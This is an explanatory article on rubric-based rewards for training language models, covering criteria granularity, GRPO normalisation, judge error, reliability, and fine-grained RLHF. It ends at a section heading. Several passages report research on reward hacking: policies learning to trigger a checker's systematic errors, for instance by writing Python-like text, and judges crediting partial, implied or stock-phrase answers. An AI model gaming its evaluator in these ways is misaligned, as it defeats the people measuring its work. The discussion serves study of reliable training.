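# Coarse and Fine-Grained Evaluation Criteria in Reward Learning: Sparse Signal Against Evaluation Noise

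## How criteria become a reward, and what granularity means

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. The model writes an answer, usually several, to each prompt. Each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high scorers more likely and answers like the low scorers less likely. Developers repeat this over thousands of prompts. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and the score its reward. The policy has no ideal answer to copy and learns only from the reward, so the scoring method limits what it can learn.

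The score usually comes from one of four sources. People can rate the answers. A reward model, a second network trained on many human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, can rate them instead. A program can check the result, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a final number with an answer key. Or a judge, usually another language model, can decide which requirements on a written list the answer meets.

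Each of these has problems. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* explains that reward models need large numbers of human comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. Programs are harder to fool, but they only work where a machine can check the outcome, which covers much of mathematics and coding but very little of medical advice. Even there they make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of such errors, cites an audit in which four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. Language-model judges can handle open-ended questions, but Wolfe notes that they favor longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers they wrote themselves, and that they have difficulty judging questions they could not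 solve. The written list of requirements grew out of attempts to make these judges more reliable by giving them more detailed instructions.

### The rubric reward

One stated requirement is a criterion, and the whole list, usually with weights, is a rubric. Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. A rubric for the reply might hold four criteria:

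- the reply warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5);
- it tells her to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen (weight 3);
- it suggests a safer painkiller to ask about, such as paracetamol (weight 3);
- it uses plain language (weight 1).

For each criterion the judge returns a verdict, 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into a reward by adding up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and dividing by the total weight:

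reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, v its verdict and k the number of criteria. A reply that gives the warning in plain language and does nothing else earns 6 of the 12 points, or 0.5. The division puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. If the rubric has a single criterion, which is as coarse as a rubric can be, and a program supplies the verdict, the formula gives the ordinary right-or-wrong reward of mathematics training.

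Papers differ in how they turn criteria into a reward. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so avoiding one adds to the score. *CoCA* (2026) divides by the positive points only, so a faultless answer scores 1 even when some criteria carry negative points. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues let the judge award part of a criterion's weight and give it a source passage that the policy never receives. Some systems give the judge the rubric and ask for one overall score instead of summing over the criteria.

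### GRPO and the advantage

Next, an algorithm has to convert rewards into changes to the policy. Much of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The method it grew out of trains an extra network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, Bhattarai and colleagues 32. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

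advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the group's rewards, and in practice programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a reward above the group's average gets a positive advantage, and training makes its tokens (words and word fragments) more probable. An answer with a reward below the average gets a negative advantage, and its tokens become less probable. If every answer in the group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

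Only differences within the group therefore affect training. A judge that gave every reply to the warfarin question a tenth of a point too much would do no harm, because the group mean would rise by the same amount. If the judge gave the extra tenth only to long replies, it would train the policy to write long replies.

When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the spread is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If a group's rubric scores differ by only a few hundredths, the division also scales those differences up to normal size, whether they reflect a real difference in quality or a judge's error. *CoCA* omits the division to avoid giving too much weight to groups with little spread. Bhattarai and colleagues keep it, but compare each answer with the average of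 the *other* answers in its group. So papers that report using GRPO do not always use exactly the same formula.

### Four meanings of granularity

Granularity is how finely an evaluation divides quality. The literature uses "granularity" and "fine-grained" for at least four properties, and a designer can change any one of them without changing the others. The reply to the patient illustrates this.

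The criterion about bleeding can have two levels, met or not met. It can also have three: 0 if the reply leaves bleeding out, 1 if it mentions a risk in passing, and 2 if it explains the risk and names warning signs such as black stools. With three levels, a passing mention earns partial credit, but someone has to decide where a passing mention ends and an explanation begins, and the judge has to apply that distinction consistently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and written descriptions of several levels as a middle ground.

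**Number of criteria.** A clinic could ask only whether the reply is good, or it could ask the four questions above, or fifteen. Bhattarai and colleagues work out how the number of criteria affects the number of possible rewards. A single yes-or-no check allows two rewards, and each further yes-or-no criterion can double that number. Four criteria give sixteen combinations, but some have the same total, so the weights in the example yield eleven distinct scores. The extra scores matter most early in training, when almost every answer is flawed and a single pass-or-fail check would fail them all.

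But criteria can be split too finely. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) argues that the signal degrades when the usual advice to test one thing per criterion is taken literally, and recommends testing the smallest *meaningful* unit instead. For example, if the bleeding warning were split into "mentions ibuprofen", "mentions warfarin" and "mentions bleeding", a reply that tells the patient not to worry about bleeding when she takes ibuprofen with warfarin would earn all three points.

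So far the judge has graded the whole reply, but it could instead grade each sentence, each step of an argument, or even each token. Suppose a reply contains three sound sentences and one that recommends a dangerous dose. With one score for the whole reply, GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so training encourages or discourages the sound sentences along with the dangerous one. Sentence-level scores would let training discourage only the dangerous sentence. But the judge would still have to read the rest of the reply, because a sentence such as "a small amount is fine" may be right or wrong depending on what came before it. Shan and Shao add that someone must first decide what counts as a step, and that this decision is not trivial.

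**Specificity of wording.** "The reply is medically sound" and "the reply states that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" are both single yes-or-no criteria about the whole reply. The vague version relies on the judge's own medical knowledge, which two runs of the same judge may apply differently. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* treats ambiguous phrasing as a cause of noise in the judge's verdicts. A precisely worded criterion can still reward the wrong thing. The same paper gives the example of a user who asks for help with her Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of her request rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary, and a policy trained on it will learn to produce them.

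A rubric with twenty vague yes-or-no criteria and a rubric with one precise criterion scored on five levels are both fine-grained in some sense, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same results.

### Random and systematic judge error

Any verdict can be wrong, and how much damage a wrong verdict does depends heavily on whether the error is random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as a keyword or a format. A judge that occasionally misreads a reply to the patient makes random errors, while one that credits any reply containing "consult your doctor", whatever the advice around it, makes systematic errors.

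The policy can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones, because nothing it writes makes random errors more frequent. Egashira and colleagues tested the difference on long decimal sums, where a program can compute the true answer, by deliberately adding errors to the checker. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in one format, because the model stopped using that format. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. Because the errors were planted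 in an arithmetic checker, the results show what systematic error can do rather than what a typical rubric judge does.

The evidence that Gupta and Joshi collect suggests that rubric judges are too lenient. Measured against a panel of stronger models, one weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and rejected 6.8% of met ones; on science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The mistakes also seem to follow patterns, which a policy can learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the cases in which a judge credited a criterion and the panel disagreed. In 36.0% of them the judge had accepted part of a compound requirement as the whole, in 34.6% it had credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it had matched the criterion too loosely. The weaker of their two judges made about seven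 times as many such mistakes as the stronger, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on separate criteria are independent and centre on zero, they partly cancel in the weighted sum, and cancel more as the number of criteria grows. Errors that lean the same way do not cancel, however many criteria the rubric has. Independence is also a strong assumption when one model judges every criterion. Adding more models as judges may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes because they tend to make the same mistakes.

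A rubric can also omit an important criterion, and no improvement in the judge can fix that. If the rubric for the warfarin question had no criterion about bleeding, a perfect judge would still reward a dangerous reply.

### The trade-off

Coarse criteria give many answers the same score, so the policy learns little from them. Finer criteria separate those answers, but they require more judgments, or harder ones, and GRPO updates the policy on false score differences exactly as it does on real ones. Finer grading therefore helps only if most of the extra differences are real.

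Both effects appear in experiments. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that in a search task with a hit-or-miss reward, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward to learn from. A denser reward based only on retrieval scores restored the differences, but retrieval was no better than without query rewriting. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards in the same training set-up. It found that the right-or-wrong reward was too sparse, a single overall rating was dense but noisy, and yes-or-no verdicts on explicit criteria worked best.

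The four kinds of granularity probably do not add the same amount of noise. Extra levels require the judge to make finer distinctions, which should make each verdict less reliable. More specific wording should make the verdict easier, provided it is specific about the right thing. Shan and Shao report results consistent with this from EvoLM, a system in which a language model learns to write the rubrics. With small judges of 1.7 billion parameters, the model had to write more precise criteria, and the resulting policies were better than those from judges of up to 32 billion parameters, which tolerated vague criteria.

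Shan and Shao's August 2026 survey lists granularity effects among the field's established findings, but adds that finer criteria bring their full benefit only where the judge can apply them reliably. Granularity seems to matter, but it is much harder to tell from the literature how much it matters or which kind to refine first. The surveyed methods use different base models, benchmarks and training set-ups, and Shan and Shao warn against comparing the reported numbers directly. When a team reports a gain from finer criteria, part of that gain may come from its judge or its base model.

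## One group of eight answers, graded coarsely and finely

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how large each side of the trade-off can be. A policy is learning to write hospital discharge summaries. Each summary has to get 20 items right, including the diagnosis, every drug and its dose, and the date of the next appointment. The policy writes eight summaries for each patient, and GRPO compares them.

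### All or nothing on twenty items

Suppose the grader never makes a mistake and passes a summary only if all 20 items are right. If the policy gets each item right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a summary passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. All eight summaries in a group fail with probability (1 − 0.122)⁸, or about 35%. They then all score 0, so every advantage is zero, even if one summary has one mistake and another has four. If the policy gets each item right with probability 0.8, only 1.2% of summaries pass, and 91% of groups contain no pass.

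Partial credit restores the differences between scores within a group. If a summary's score is the share of items it gets right, the policy with the 0.9 rate averages 18 items out of 20, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. At either the 0.9 or the 0.8 rate, all eight summaries then have the same score in fewer than one group in 10,000.

Real items would not be independent. A policy that misreads the chart on one attempt will probably get several items wrong in that summary, so more summaries would have no errors for the same average. The 35% and 91% are therefore somewhat too high.

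Sampling more answers also helps, but it isn't always enough. With 16 summaries instead of eight, the share of groups without a pass falls from 35% to 13% at the 0.9 rate. At the 0.8 rate, 48% of groups still contain no pass with 64 summaries per patient.

Groups in which every answer gets the same reward, called zero-variance groups, are common in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give their frequency for right-or-wrong rewards as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer is right and G is the size of the group. The first term is the chance that every answer is right, and the second is the chance that every answer is wrong. They applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce a zero-variance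 group. The figure falls to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64, and it can't fall below about 11%, because the model solved that share of the problems either every time or never. These percentages are for a fixed model. The proportion of zero-variance groups rose during a simulated training run because more problems became easy enough to solve every time.

A zero-variance group may still affect the policy slightly, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model only on 190 problems that it had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, so training on these problems mostly kept the model near its starting point.

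A difference in reward doesn't guarantee learning either. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied mathematics prompts that improved slowly under GRPO with groups of eight. These prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, against 3.13 for prompts that the model learned normally, so a lack of reward differences probably explains part of the slow improvement. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average normally learned prompt and still improved slowly.

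### How the spread of rewards affects the speed of learning

Rewards can also differ too little between answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The result holds however accurate the reward is, because accuracy here counts only how many pairs of answers the reward puts in the right order, and a reward can order every pair correctly while giving all the likely answers nearly the same score.

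They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. One of the rewards they trained with ranked answers exactly as the stand-in did but compressed the gaps between their scores, which reduced the variance to 0.111. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Across all the rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

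This is some of the best evidence that an evaluator should separate answers as well as rank them, though more spread in the scores is not always better. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much. Long training on an imperfect reward could also make the true reward fall.

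The result applies only partly to GRPO. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and the main experiments used RLOO, which also compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation. GRPO's division should remove much of the disadvantage of small reward differences, but it cannot help when answers receive the same reward.

Razin and colleagues also show that a reward with high variance for one policy can have low variance for another. This is true of the discharge summaries too. At a rate of 0.95 per item, the strict pass mark gives every answer the same grade in only 3% of groups, so a designer could reasonably use it for a strong policy but not for a weak one.

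### Discarding groups without differences

The best-known remedy keeps the criteria but changes which groups the algorithm uses. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, continuing until the batch is full. It does this because zero-variance groups take up places in the batch. As the policy improves, fewer prompts contribute to each update, which makes it noisier.

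They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers per prompt, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes brought the score to 42%, and discarding zero-variance groups raised it to 50%. The team added the changes one after another, so the eight-point gain is the effect of discarding on top of the other four, and discarding alone might have added more or less. The extra sampling added little time in their system because the longest answers largely determined how long each step took, and training needed fewer steps.

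By contrast, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with groups of eight the method required more sampling and did not improve accuracy. Its explanation is that the method can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. Yu and colleagues discard whole groups, so the two studies may have tested different procedures.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more generally that discarding tied groups biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, because hard prompts are the most likely to produce ties. Its method samples more answers for hard prompts, giving them more chances to produce a success. Among the alternatives listed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before sampling, and RL-ZVP gives tied answers nonzero advantages based on how uncertain the policy was about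 each token.

None of these methods shows which of two failed answers was better. For the discharge summaries at the 0.8 rate, discarding would mean sampling about eleven groups for each one kept. The ten discarded groups would contain summaries with anywhere from one mistake to eight or more, and finer criteria would use those differences.

### Eight equal answers and a wrong verdict

Now suppose that all eight summaries are faultless and that the judge gets 1% of its verdicts wrong at random. There is nothing to learn from this group, so the best outcome is eight equal rewards and no update. If the judge gives one verdict per summary, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 8%. If it gives 20 per summary, or 160 in all, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 80%. With 20 verdicts per summary, GRPO will therefore usually update on this group, and the update will be based entirely on the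 judge's errors.

Each finer error lowers a summary's score by only a twentieth of a point, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the benefit of that smaller loss. Suppose eight summaries would all score the same, but one loses d points by mistake. The group's mean falls by d/8, which puts the misjudged summary 7d/8 below the mean. The standard deviation of the eight rewards is √7 × d/8. Dividing the summary's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of d.

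| | One verdict per summary | Twenty verdicts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one error | 8% | 80% |
| Points lost through one error | 1 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.331 | 0.0165 |
| Advantage of the misjudged summary | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Advantage of each of the others | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| Advantage of the misjudged summary without the division | −0.875 | −0.044 |

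The calculation follows Bay and Yearick in dividing by eight to compute the variance. Programs that divide by seven give −2.47, again regardless of the error's size. The small constant added to the standard deviation is too small to matter here; Bhattarai and colleagues, for example, set it at 0.00000001. However, only about a third of the groups with 20 verdicts per summary contain exactly one error. Nearly half contain two or more, which spreads the false advantages over several summaries.

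Without the division, errors are 20 times as frequent but each has a twentieth of the effect, so their total effect on the policy is about the same as with one verdict per summary. Real differences shrink too, since a summary that omits a drug also loses only 0.05. Within a group, the division multiplies true and false differences by the same factor, so leaving it out does not make the ranking more accurate. It does change how much each group counts. A group of eight faultless summaries in which the judge makes one slip then has very little effect on the policy, whereas with the division it would have as much effect as a group in which one summary is dangerously incomplete.

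Researchers disagree about whether to divide. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it generally lowered final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. But in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on school mathematics scored 87.1% on the harder problems with the division and 84.2% without any normalization. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 0.99, while the version without the division reached 0.88.

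This evidence comes from tasks with right-or-wrong answers and probably applies little to rubrics. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so dividing by it enlarges differences at most threefold. With 20 equally weighted criteria, the smallest is 0.0165, and dividing can enlarge differences up to sixtyfold. The main argument for dividing is that it helps with hard problems where only one answer in eight succeeds, and in those cases the enlarged difference is real unless the checker has made a mistake.

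The same problem affects attempts to measure or filter the learning signal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a useful statistic, the share of prompts whose answers differ in reward. A designer can calculate it for any reward. For the eight faultless summaries, finer grading would raise it from 8% to 80%, entirely because of the judge's errors. A filter that discards only groups with zero variance would also keep every group whose rewards differ only because of those errors.

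### When more criteria make the score more reliable

Scores in a real group differ partly because the answers differ and partly because of error. The useful quantity is therefore the proportion of the spread in scores that comes from true differences between the answers, which measurement theorists call reliability. It ranges from 0, when the scores differ only through error, to 1, when they differ only because the answers do.

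Take a rubric of M equally weighted criteria. Let s be the variance in one verdict that comes from true differences between answers, and n the variance that comes from the judge's errors. Let a be the correlation between the true verdicts on two criteria, which is high if an answer that meets one tends to meet the other. Let b be the correlation between the judge's errors on two criteria. The variance of an average of M quantities, each with variance v and all pairs correlated at r, is v(1 + (M − 1)r)/M. Applying this to the true part and to the errors gives

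reliability = s(1 + (M − 1)a) / [s(1 + (M − 1)a) + n(1 + (M − 1)b)]

Suppose that answers meet each criterion 90% of the time and the judge is wrong at random 10% of the time, whether or not the criterion is met. The true verdicts have variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Because of the judge's errors, a met criterion gets an average verdict of 0.9 and an unmet one 0.1, a gap of 0.8 instead of 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the general rule that the gap shrinks to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Hence s = 0.8² × 0.09 = 0.0576. The errors have variance n = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the reliability of a single verdict is 0.0576 / 0.1476, or 0.39. More than half of the variance is error, even though the judge is right 90% of the time, because few criteria are unmet.

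With a = 0.3, the formula gives these reliabilities:

| Number of criteria | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Adding criteria makes the score more reliable if a is greater than b. If the errors are more correlated than the true verdicts, each further criterion makes the score less reliable. If the two correlations are equal, ten criteria are no more reliable than one, although they still break ties.

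Bhattarai and colleagues describe how independent errors partly cancel, which follows from a formula for the noise alone. If the errors on every criterion have the same variance, the noise in the total score is that variance divided by an effective number of criteria. This number is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The rubric for the warfarin question has weights 5, 3, 3 and 1, so its effective number is 144/44, or about 3.3. One heavy criterion makes the total depend more on a single verdict, so errors average out less.

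The formula is correct, but it sets b to zero and ignores that averaging can also shrink the true differences. If a and b are both zero, reliability stays at 0.39 however many criteria the rubric has. This was the case for the discharge summaries, whose items were independent. Partial credit broke the ties between summaries, but adding more independent items would not have made the scores more reliable.

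A criterion is nearly saturated when almost all answers meet it. It then hardly separates the answers, and verdicts on it mostly add noise. For example, if answers meet a criterion 99% of the time and the judge errs 10% of the time, the reliability of the judge's verdict is 0.07. Weighting each verdict by how informative it is could reduce this noise.

### How strongly judges' errors go together

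Whether b is smaller than a is an empirical question, and the nearest evidence comes from panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The divisor has the same form as the error term in the reliability formula. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

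The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456, and choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The results were similar on two more sets of sentence questions and on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

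*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

These correlations describe different judges answering the same question, so they don't measure b, which describes one judge answering different questions about the same answer. Using one model throughout might push b higher, since all the verdicts share its blind spots. But there is no particular reason for a judge that misreads a dose to misread the appointment date too, so b could also be much lower. If b did equal 0.39, ten criteria in the example above would have a reliability of 0.34, slightly lower than that of a single criterion. A team could estimate both correlations for its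 own rubric by having experts recheck a sample of verdicts, and would have to repeat this as judges change. Kohli allows that future models may share fewer errors.

The formula also treats the error rates as fixed. If a policy learns to trigger a judge's systematic errors, a form of reward hacking, those rates rise during training. A reliability measured beforehand would not show the increase.

### Training with imperfect verifiers

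Several teams have deliberately corrupted rewards to test how much error a training run can tolerate, which this arithmetic doesn't show. They worked mostly in mathematics and programming, where a correct verdict is available for comparison.

According to the analysis by Cai and colleagues, random errors shrink the average update but leave its direction unchanged, as long as the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers add up to less than 1. They propose two corrections. One estimates the true reward by subtracting the rate of wrong acceptances from the observed reward, then dividing by 1 minus the sum of the two rates. The other needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which is easier to estimate. A second model rechecks a random sample of the answers that the first checker rejected.

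GRPO cancels the simpler correction, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore had to apply their corrections after GRPO's normalization. They report that both corrections then outperformed uncorrected training on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and came close to training with clean rewards. The theory assumes that errors do not depend on what the answer says, but they cite judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. They report that the corrections still helped in tests with errors that broke this assumption.

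Two papers come to nearly opposite conclusions about how much error uncorrected training tolerates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that with up to 30% of the training labels wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with clean rewards. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise in its experiments. Noise of 20% to 30% lowered accuracy measurably, and at 50%, several algorithms designed to improve on GRPO still finished 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO with clean data.

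The disagreement is partly about what counts as a serious loss, since "close to clean" and "measurably worse" can describe the same difference of a few points. The first of these papers also shows in its own results that the choice of model matters. Wrong labels also affect training differently from wrong verdicts by a rubric judge. If the answer key is wrong and none of the eight sampled answers matches it, they all score 0 and GRPO ignores the group. A rubric judge that errs on one criterion for one answer instead creates a false difference within the group. Evidence that training tolerates 30% wrong labels is therefore not evidence that it tolerates a judge with the same error rate.

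A programming experiment comes closer to the situation with rubrics, because each program has to pass several unit tests, which work much like separate criteria. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) arranged the test results for a group of programs in a grid and flipped some of them at random. In the finest setting, each result had an independent chance of being wrong. In the coarsest, the noise corrupted either the whole grid or none of it. These settings vary how strongly the errors are correlated, much as b does in the formula, and the paper concludes, as its title suggests, that training can cope with them. But the experiment drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the policy never faced lasting patterns of mistakes that it could learn to exploit, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued in rubric judges.

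## Fine-Grained RLHF and step-level rewards: grading parts of an answer

As early as 2017, researchers training simulated robots and video-game players had to decide how large a piece of behaviour to grade.

### Clip length in preference learning

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies without showing them the score of the game or task. People watched two short clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better one, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. It gave each moment of a clip a reward r and compared the totals:

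P(A preferred to B) = exp(sum of r in A) / [exp(sum of r in A) + exp(sum of r in B)]

People judged clips, but the policy received a reward at every moment. The reward model learned to divide the credit among those moments by fitting many comparisons at once.

Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare clips lasting one to two seconds. Raters took a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare entire runs. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as they had, using less than ten times as much human time.

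They also tried single frames on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Rater confusion can't be the cause, because a program that knew the true reward made all 700 comparisons in these runs. A comparison of two frames provides less information even when every judgment is correct.

Grading smaller pieces can also bring back ties. In Atari games that rarely award points, two clips often both earn nothing, so the program labels them equal. Christiano and colleagues note that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips instead of single moments. So finer grading won't necessarily fix a sparse reward if most of the small pieces look equally good.

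Human raters also made errors. The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. In the game Qbert, the policy never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, annotators choose between whole answers, and the policy receives one reward at the end of each answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark the errors in each answer instead. The policy answered ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, usually in a short paragraph. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error, and another on ordinary preferences for comparison.

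| What the reward model predicts | Piece graded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | 57.2% of pairs |

Two annotators marked the same 300 answers to check their agreement. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant and whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues chose the size of the graded pieces based on this agreement. Missing information has no location in the answer, so they graded it over the whole answer. Grading the smallest piece on which evaluators can agree seems a good general rule.

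Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, and annotators agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better overall. The reward model for missing information was also more accurate than the one for overall preference. It got 70.9% of pairs right, while the overall preference model did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Since both models grade whole answers, the difference can't come from grading smaller pieces of text, and probably comes from asking a more specific question.

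During training, the policy received a reward of +1 or −1, multiplied by a weight, at the last token of each sentence or part of a sentence, and a completeness reward at the end of the answer. Human evaluators then compared its answers to 200 test questions with those of the policy trained on preferences, and found that it made fewer errors of both marked types. They rated the new policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and equally complete in the rest. Overall, they preferred the new policy's answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the old policy's on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

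This comparison changes the kind of feedback, the number of reward models and the size of the pieces at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The separate rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factual reward model accepted fell from 86% to 76%. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes that they inspected involved background information.

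A second experiment isolates the size of the piece much better. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and an existing toxicity detector supplied the reward. In one version the detector scored the finished text. In the other it scored the text after each sentence, and the sentence's reward was the resulting fall in toxicity. If p₀ is the toxicity before the first sentence and p₃ the toxicity after the third, the rewards add up to

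(p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) = p₀ − p₃

The intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added, so for a given prompt the total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The two versions differ only in when the reward arrives. If the detector overrates the toxicity after the first sentence, the first sentence's reward is too low and the second's is too high by the same amount.

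Training reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards and to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text. (Each figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations per prompt, averaged over prompts.) Sentence-level rewards also reduced toxicity faster and kept the text more fluent. Assigning credit more precisely can therefore help even when the evaluator is no more accurate. However, the texts were very short, at most 48 tokens, and the same detector supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores. Sentence-level rewards also required one detector call per sentence instead of one per text.

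### Process reward models and their labels

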